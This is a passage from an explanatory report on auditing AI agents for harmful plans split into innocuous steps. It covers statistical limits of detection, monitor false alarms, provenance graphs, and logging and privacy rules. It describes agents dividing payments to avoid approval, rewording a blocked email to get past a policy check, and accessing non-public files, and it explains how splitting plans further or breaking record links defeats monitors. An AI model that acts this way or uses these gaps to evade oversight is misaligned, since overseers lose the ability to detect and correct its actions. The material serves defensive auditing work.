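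*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to scores for agents' steps, but to predict failed tasks rather than harm. The method doesn't assume that the scores are independent. It uses past runs with known outcomes to learn the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence so far, then sets a threshold using runs that succeeded. Across six datasets, it controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the alternatives tested. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful runs, and guaranteeing 0.01% requires about 30,000. To use the method against split plans, a company would also need examples of such plans for it to learn from.

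### A few weak signals among many

Even when nobody knows which steps belong together, an auditor can check whether a log contains more fairly high scores than chance would produce. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this, called *higher criticism*, from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

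For a log of n steps, the auditor chooses a level p, such as 5%, and finds the score that only a fraction p of ordinary steps would exceed. If a fraction F of the log's steps exceed it, the statistic is:

HC(p) = √n × (F − p) / √(p(1 − p))

This is the excess of high scores, measured in standard deviations. For Tukey's psychologist it is about −0.4, so there is no excess. Donoho and Jin calculate it at many levels and take the highest value, so the auditor needn't know in advance how many signals there are or how strong they are. One use they suggest is detecting covert radio messages that slightly raise the power at a few frequencies, which may change at random.

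In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated sets of a million scores, of which about 1,000 had a mean of 2. Higher criticism clearly separated these sets from purely random ones. About 32 scores would exceed 4 in a random set, and the signals add about 23 more, which is a clear excess. But an investigator couldn't tell which of the roughly 55 high scores were the real signals. The test can therefore justify investigating a log, but not making an accusation about a particular session.

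The plan is much harder to detect in the log of 2,000 steps. About 110 scores would exceed 1.6 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the plan adds only three.

### Below the detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also describe how weak and rare signals can be before every test fails. They express the share ε of steps that belong to the plan, and the shift μ in their mean score, through two numbers, β and r:

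ε = n^(−β)  μ = √(2r log n)

A higher β means rarer signals, and a higher r means stronger ones. For β between 0.5 and 0.75, the *detection boundary* is r = β − 0.5. If r is above the boundary, higher criticism makes almost no errors once the log is long enough. If r is below it, no method does better than guessing as the log grows. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the same boundary with a different method.

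In the example, ε is 1% and n is 2,000, so β is log 100 / log 2,000, or about 0.61. The shift of 0.8 gives r = 0.64 / (2 log 2,000), or about 0.04. Detection would require an r of about 0.11, which corresponds to a shift of 1.27, so the plan is well below the boundary.

The boundary describes logs that grow without limit while β and r stay the same, so it doesn't settle what is possible in one log of 2,000 steps. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples, and they leave open how well the theory describes small ones. A bound from Addario-Berry and colleagues applies to finite logs. If the plan could be any 20 of the 2,000 steps, the false-positive rate and the miss rate of any test on the scores add up to at least 0.78, compared with 1 for guessing.

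A small change to their proof gives a limit on recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio for the whole log has a variance of at most 0.195 when all the steps are ordinary. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this means:

recall ≤ 0.01 + √(0.195 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5.4%

No method that uses only these scores can do better, however capable the AI model behind it. Adding up all the scores gives a recall of 2.5%, almost half of the maximum possible. Even with a shift of 1.27, exactly on the boundary, the same calculation shows that recall can't exceed about 12%.

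But these limits apply only to an auditor who has nothing except the scores. The same 20 scores gave a recall of 89% once the auditor knew which ones they were. A real log also contains recipients, times, files and amounts, which can connect steps to one another and provide evidence that per-step scores leave out.

### Fifteen thousand flags

Plans that leave a clear trace can still be hard to find if they are rare. The clustering monitor described earlier had a false-positive rate of 1.47% when it caught 65.8% of campaigns. On a million harmless conversations, that rate produces 14,700 false flags. The table counts each plan that the monitor catches as one flag.

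| Real plans | Plans caught | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 14,700 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,700 | 4.3% |

With ten real plans, a reviewer would find one for about every 2,200 flags. Reviewing every flag, at five minutes each, would take about 1,200 hours. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the software's performance.

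Likelihood ratios explain the result. A flag is 65.8/1.47, or about 45, times as likely for a plan as for a harmless conversation. If the odds of a plan were 1 to 100,000 before the flag, they are about 1 to 2,200 after it. To reach even odds, the auditor would need a total log likelihood ratio of 11.5. At 0.32 per step, that takes about 36 plan steps, but the example has only 20. If the auditor wanted half the alerts to be real at these odds, the stricter threshold would reduce recall from 89% to about 13%, even if the auditor knew exactly how to group the steps.

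Deployed monitors can raise far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to review. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This doesn't measure its recall for split plans, because employees may miss those too.

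Even 14,700 false flags may be acceptable if each one leads only to a second automated check.

### Where the model breaks

The example assumes that scores are independent, but scores from the same monitor are often correlated. If a monitor scores one of a firm's invoices as slightly odd, it will probably score the others the same way. If each pair of the 20 scores has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their total rises from 4.5 to 7.6. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 8.6%. If the auditor raises the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, recall falls from 89% to about 41%.

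The ratio of 3,800 for nine payments just under the limit is also unreliable, because the payments may not be independent. An honest supplier might charge 4,900 for every delivery of paper, so once the auditor has seen one such payment, the other eight add little evidence.

Known correlations can help, however. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) modifies the test to use the correlations between scores, which the standard version largely ignores. In the extreme case, where the noise is identical in every score, the auditor can subtract it.

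An actor who adapts to the detector can also change the scores. A likelihood ratio learned from last year's plans may be wrong for this year's. Higher criticism depends less on such knowledge, but it still works only if some steps score higher than ordinary work. More steps help the auditor if each remains equally suspicious. With 80 steps at a mean of 0.8, adding up the scores of the right steps would catch nearly every plan. But if the total suspicion stays at 16 and is spread over 80 steps, the mean is 0.2 and recall falls to about 30%. The effect of splitting a plan further therefore depends on how quickly suspicion per step falls as the steps get smaller, which only experiments with real agents can measure.

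In the hardest case, the steps of a harmful plan have exactly the same distribution of scores as ordinary work. The mean shift is then zero and every likelihood ratio is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the total is still zero after a thousand steps. Sadhuka and colleagues note that their own method has the same limit and can do no better than random guessing if successful and failed runs have the same distribution of scores.

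Steps that look ordinary one at a time can still form an unusual group. *Detection of correlations* (2011) studies data in which every value alone follows the same normal distribution, but a small subset of the values is correlated. A test can sometimes find that subset by checking how the values vary together, but not by checking each value separately. Similarly, each of the nine payments of 4,900 may be ordinary while their total is very unusual.

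## What an auditor would need to collect and compare

An auditor can combine weak evidence from separate steps only if they know which steps belong together. In the 20-step example, knowing this raised recall from 2.5% to 89%. Cross-session analysis therefore depends on someone being able to link the right records legally and at an acceptable cost. Spending limits depend less on such links, but even a company that only totals payments by owner has to connect each supplier to its owner. Whether an auditor can make these links depends mostly on what the harness and other systems recorded months earlier.

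### Records and the links between them

The table lists what an auditor would need and how each item helps with the purchasing agent's nine payments of 4,900.

| What the auditor needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A stable identity for each actor | Did the same agent make all nine payments? |
| Delegation records | Who told the agent to pay, and did it hand the task to a subagent? |
| Links between parent and child sessions | Did one session start or instruct another? |
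| Exact arguments | How much money went to which bank account? |
| Lineage of data and files | Where did the amount and the account number come from? |
| Snapshots of the affected system | How did the supplier register and approval rules change during March? |
| Retention longer than the plan | Do records of the first payment still exist when somebody examines the last? |

Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant log entry lacks a field that a policy check requires, no number of other entries lets an auditor decide whether the policy was followed. To check a limit on total payments, for example, the auditor needs the payee, amount, date and approval of each payment. If the log omits payees, the auditor can't check the limit, even if the log records a million payments.

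The log also needs to include the refused attempts that SWE-agent's logs left out. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changes an email after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format for linking records. All the records of one workflow share a *trace identifier*, and each has a *parent identifier* that names the event that led to it. In the paper's example, a user's request has the identifier int-001. The agent then creates a calendar event, and the record of this action, act-456, names int-001 as its parent. When the agent gives a subagent permission to send email, the record of that handover, del-789, names act-456 as its parent. An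 auditor can therefore trace the handover back to the request.

These identifiers wouldn't link the nine payments, though. Sessions that start separately are separate workflows, so each payment would have its own trace identifier and the nine would have no common parent. To link them, the auditor would need an identifier that lasts longer than a workflow, such as the agent's own, or evidence that one session read a file that another had written.

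### How links break

An article in Infosecurity Magazine warns that agents are hard to identify when they work through shared service accounts or borrowed user tokens. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a bank login that two other agents and four clerks also use. The auditor can still add up the payments to supplier S-17 but can't tell from the bank's records who made them. If the agent instead uses a different employee's token each day, the nine payments appear under nine names, and a search by actor finds only one payment of 4,900 for each.

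Lineage is lost when data passes through an unrecorded step. For example, an agent might copy an account number from an emailed invoice into its notes file, and a later session might use it for a payment. The log entry for the payment would list the notes file as the source. Unless the harness kept the file's old versions and recorded which session made each edit, the auditor can't tell whether the number came from a clerk or from a stranger's email.

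Several firms may also hold parts of the evidence. The model provider has the prompts, the company running the harness has the tool calls, and the bank has the transfers. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes this problem for banks that use agents to check new clients, where the parties holding the data don't share it.

Late notification can leave an auditor without logs to compare. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, a government agency, was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. An organization that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have had no record of the access to compare with OpenAI's records.

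### Searching back from a harmful effect

Investigators of computer intrusions have long used linked records. They build a *provenance graph*, whose nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. An edge shows that one node affected another, such as a process writing a file. Investigators follow the edges back from a harmful effect to its causes, and can then follow edges forward from a cause to find its other effects.

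The same search works for an agent's actions. Suppose a company discovers that it paid a supplier's invoice into the wrong account:

payment ← account number in the supplier register ← edit made in session 4 ← invoice attached to an email ← unknown sender

Searching forward from the edit in session 4 would find every other payment that used the false account number.

These graphs quickly become too large to search by hand. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for detecting and investigating intrusions, describes an attack simulated by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The intruder gets in through a web browser, leaves programs on the machine, and returns a few days later to scan the network. The graph has 690,000 nodes and 32.4 million edges, but only about 3,119 log entries, or 0.01%, relate to the attack.

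Tracing an event back to its causes is also difficult because the number of possible causes multiplies at each step. If every event has five possible causes, there are almost ten million paths ten steps back. Some nodes also connect to nearly everything. For example, a search that passes through a company's bank account reaches all of the company's payments. An agent's notes file has the same effect. If 100 sessions in turn read and rewrite one file, the last session may depend on the other 99 and on everything they read.

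*Kairos* reduces the graph by looking for unusual events. A neural network learns from ordinary activity and then predicts each new event from the history of the nodes involved. Events that it predicts badly count as suspicious. The system divides time into windows and joins those that share suspicious nodes, so it can connect activity from different days. When the combined score of the joined windows is high enough, it raises an alarm and draws a summary. For the DARPA attack, the summary had 29 edges and 20 nodes and matched the known course of the attack almost perfectly.

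This reduction keeps unusual events and discards ordinary ones, so the summary may omit a split plan if every step looks ordinary. Cheng and colleagues also assume that no attacker is active while the system learns what is normal, and that the logs are intact.

### Provenance graphs for agents

Researchers began applying this approach to AI agents more recently. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph of one agent run, with a node for the user's prompt and one for each tool call. An edge shows that an argument of a call, such as an account number, came from the prompt or from an earlier call. Tracing each argument is more precise than linking a payment to everything the agent had read, so a backward search has fewer paths to follow.

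The system also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. If an agent reads a stranger's web page, follows its link to a document and takes an account number from the document, that account number has a depth of 2. *Agent-Sentry* treats a value with no known source as hostile.

*LEDGER* (2026), which is unrelated to the ledger of Dai and colleagues, runs a tracing program alongside an agent session. A reviewer can start from one of the agent's conclusions and follow links to the actions and source records behind it.

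Both systems build their graphs from a single run or session, so neither would connect nine sessions on its own. To extend them, a company would have to record the lineage of everything passed between sessions, including notes, files and database entries.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that tested the whole chain of provenance. Few of the works reported tamper-evident traces. The survey started with 15 papers and added others by following citations, so it may have missed some work.

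Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. An auditor who traces an account number to an email still has to check whether the sender had any right to change that number.

### Auditing the nine payments

Zhao recommends that auditors agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. The audit below starts with that agreement and adds the checks needed for a harmful plan split into innocuous steps.

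1. **Fix the claims.** The auditor and the company agree to test three claims about March 2026. No supplier received more than 5,000 in total without a manager's approval, the payments to any one supplier were for separate purchases, and the agent did not divide purchases to avoid approval. They also agree on which records count and who supplies them. An auditor who tried out groupings until one looked suspicious would eventually find one by chance.
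2. **Reconcile the records.** The auditor gets the statement directly from the bank and compares it with the harness's log in both directions. Each shows the same nine payments to S-17. The complete log of the approval system has no approval for them.
3. **Link the sessions.** The auditor groups the payments by supplier, supplier's owner, receiving account, order number and the person or schedule that started each session.
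4. **Test the combined effect.** The payments to S-17 add up to 44,100. The total passed 5,000 with the second payment, on 3 March.
5. **Review the accumulated state.** The auditor compares the supplier register, the approval rules and the agent's permissions at the start and end of March, and checks what the company received for its money.
6. **Look for an innocent explanation.** Somebody who didn't do the earlier steps looks for delivery notes, contracts and similar payments in other years. The agent's own explanation is not enough, since METR's AI readers were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were investigating.
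7. **Report each claim separately.** Each is supported, contradicted or undecidable, and for an undecidable claim the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

The fifth and sixth steps might show that the warehouse received nine loads of paper for the annual catalogue, each with its own order, and that the company had ordered paper the same way in March 2025, before it had an agent. Or they might show that the warehouse received one machine, for which the supplier had quoted a single price of 44,100.

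| Claim | Nine loads of paper | One machine |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier received more than 5,000 without approval | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The payments were for separate purchases | Supported | Contradicted |
| The agent did not divide a purchase to avoid approval | Supported | Undecidable |

The quotation shows that the company made one purchase, but it doesn't show why the company paid in nine parts. The supplier might have asked for installments. The auditor should list the agent's prompts and notes files as the missing records.

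The company had no rule about totals in March, so the first verdict doesn't establish a violation. But the company would have reason to investigate the machine further.

If the company has lost a record, such as the hour of grant logs in Zhao's email example, the auditor should report the loss but not treat it as proof of wrongdoing.

### Measuring what the audit misses

An audit that finds no split plans may have missed some. A company can estimate what share of split plans its audit catches by planting harmless test cases. A small team could move the company's own money between its own accounts, or copy invented customer records, in patterns that the audit should catch. The team keeps the list of test cases sealed from the auditors. The team should also include innocent look-alikes, such as real daily deliveries, to measure false alarms.

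Zhao proposes a similar test but has not run it. The testers would plant known violations, then remove fields, entries or the independent record. They would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false findings of a violation, and time each check. For example, they could plant nine unapproved payments of 4,900 to a test supplier and check the claim that no supplier received more than 5,000 without approval.

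| Records given to the auditor | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Complete log and bank statement | Contradicted |
| Log without amounts, no bank statement | Undecidable |
| Log cut to one payment and signed again, with bank statement | Contradicted |
| Log cut to one payment and signed again, no bank statement | Undecidable |

An auditor who answers "supported" in the last row has mistaken a valid signature for a complete log.

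The number of test cases limits how precise the result can be. If the audit finds 45 of 60 planted cases, its measured recall is 75%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 63% to 84%. If it finds all of 30 planted cases, its true recall could still be about 90%. The test also covers only the kinds of plan that the audit team thought of, so someone outside the team should design some of the cases.

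### What the law and draft standards require

The EU AI Act requires logging but leaves out most of what this audit would need. Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor systems after they reach the market and monitor their operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record.

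Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the systems' providers.

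Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to catch a slow plan. Suppose an agent pays a supplier 4,900 on the second day of each month from January to September, and the company deletes each log entry after six months. An auditor who arrives on 31 December will find log entries only for the July, August and September payments, which total 14,700 instead of 44,100. The bank would probably still have records of all nine transfers, but the prompts and tool calls for the first six would be gone.

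These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that those for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I now start on 2 August 2028.

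The amendments didn't reword Articles 12, 19 or 26, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission may limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these logging duties would not apply to it.

A draft from the IETF (2026), the body behind many internet standards, is more specific. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, list seven minimum fields for audit events:

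- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier for linking related events
- the risk assessment behind the decision
- any later correction or withdrawal of access, with its cause

An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it in September 2026 with a version called AIMS (AI Identity Management System). It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

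The minimum fields don't include an action's arguments, so a log could meet this minimum and show nine permitted payments without recording their amounts or recipients. According to Zhao, the security organization OWASP does ask for such arguments in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*.

| What the auditor needs | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | AIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Stable actor identity | Not specified | Required |
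| Delegation records | Not specified | User or system required, full chain recommended |
| Links between sessions | Not specified | Event identifier required, full chain recommended |
| Exact arguments | Not specified | Not required |
| Lineage of data and files | Only some biometric data | Not required |
| System snapshots | Not specified | Not required |
| Retention | At least six months | Each deployment decides |

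By September 2026, the AI system logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European logging standard prEN 18229-1 was under approval. Zhao could not read either, so Zhao's review doesn't establish whether they fill these gaps.

A company could therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to audit its agents for split plans. To audit for them, it will have to choose the missing log fields itself.

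### The cost of keeping enough

Writing the records adds fairly little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and making a tamper-evident record. Storing and reviewing all the records costs much more than writing them. METR's review cost about $300 in AI credits per transcript, which would be affordable for nine sessions but not for every session at a large company.

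Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily instead of logging every reasoning step and tool call. They point to network security, where companies may record only one data packet in a thousand. They also describe how Anthropic cut the extra computation for a safety classifier from 23% to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and analyzing only the suspicious part in depth.

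Both methods can discard the evidence of a split plan. If a company kept a random tenth of its payment entries, it would keep two or more of the nine payments only about 23% of the time. A light check that looks at each action alone might pass all nine.

A better compromise is to keep a short record of every consequential action and the full text of only some. Suppose a company's agents take a million such actions a day. Short records of 500 bytes each would take up about 180 gigabytes a year, while full records of 50 kilobytes each, including prompts and reasoning, would take up about 18 terabytes. An auditor could use the short records to add up payments, but not to study their purpose.

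Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, suggests a similar division for outside checkpoints, with immediate ones for important events such as permission changes and periodic ones for batches of routine messages. A company has to choose the important categories carefully, because the routine actions in a split plan may add up to something serious.

### What linked records reveal about people

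Agent records that are easier to link also reveal more about the people who use the agent. A year of an employee's prompts might contain information about their health, family and job applications. The Digital Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. Data protection law requires *data minimization*, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a stated purpose, and limits how long organizations may keep that data. Keeping every record in case a slow plan is discovered later conflicts with these requirements.

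Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that an identifier shared across services also lets those services follow a user's activity. Even without message content, the linked records can show who took part in a workflow and roughly how large it was. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or giving each service a different one. Different identifiers protect users but break the links between records, so somebody has to keep a protected table that matches the identifiers.

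They also suggest storing hashes of prompts and tool results instead of the text. Brömme similarly recommends keeping sensitive content in the company's own storage and putting only hashes on a shared ledger. Hashing works poorly for short values unless the company adds a secret to the calculation. Anyone who sees a plain hash of a payment amount can hash every whole amount up to 10,000 and find the match. As with Sello's receipts, the auditor would still need the original amounts.

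Keeping totals instead of detailed records can reduce the amount of personal data a company stores. It could compute each supplier's monthly total and keep it for several years, while deleting the prompts after six months. Those totals would still reveal the slow plan of 4,900 a month. But the company has to decide how to group the payments before it deletes the details. If it kept only totals for whole departments, nobody could later work out how much one supplier received.

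Access can also depend on what the totals show. A program could link the sessions under pseudonyms and show an analyst only the groups whose totals exceed a limit. Someone outside the analyst's team could then decide whether the evidence justifies revealing names and prompts, and the system would log each decision. A company can set this up for its own agents. A model provider that links different customers' accounts faces a harder problem, because one customer's records may contain another company's secrets. It could have an automated monitor compare the records and show a reviewer only the sessions behind an alert, but false alarms would still expose some innocent customers' records to the reviewer.
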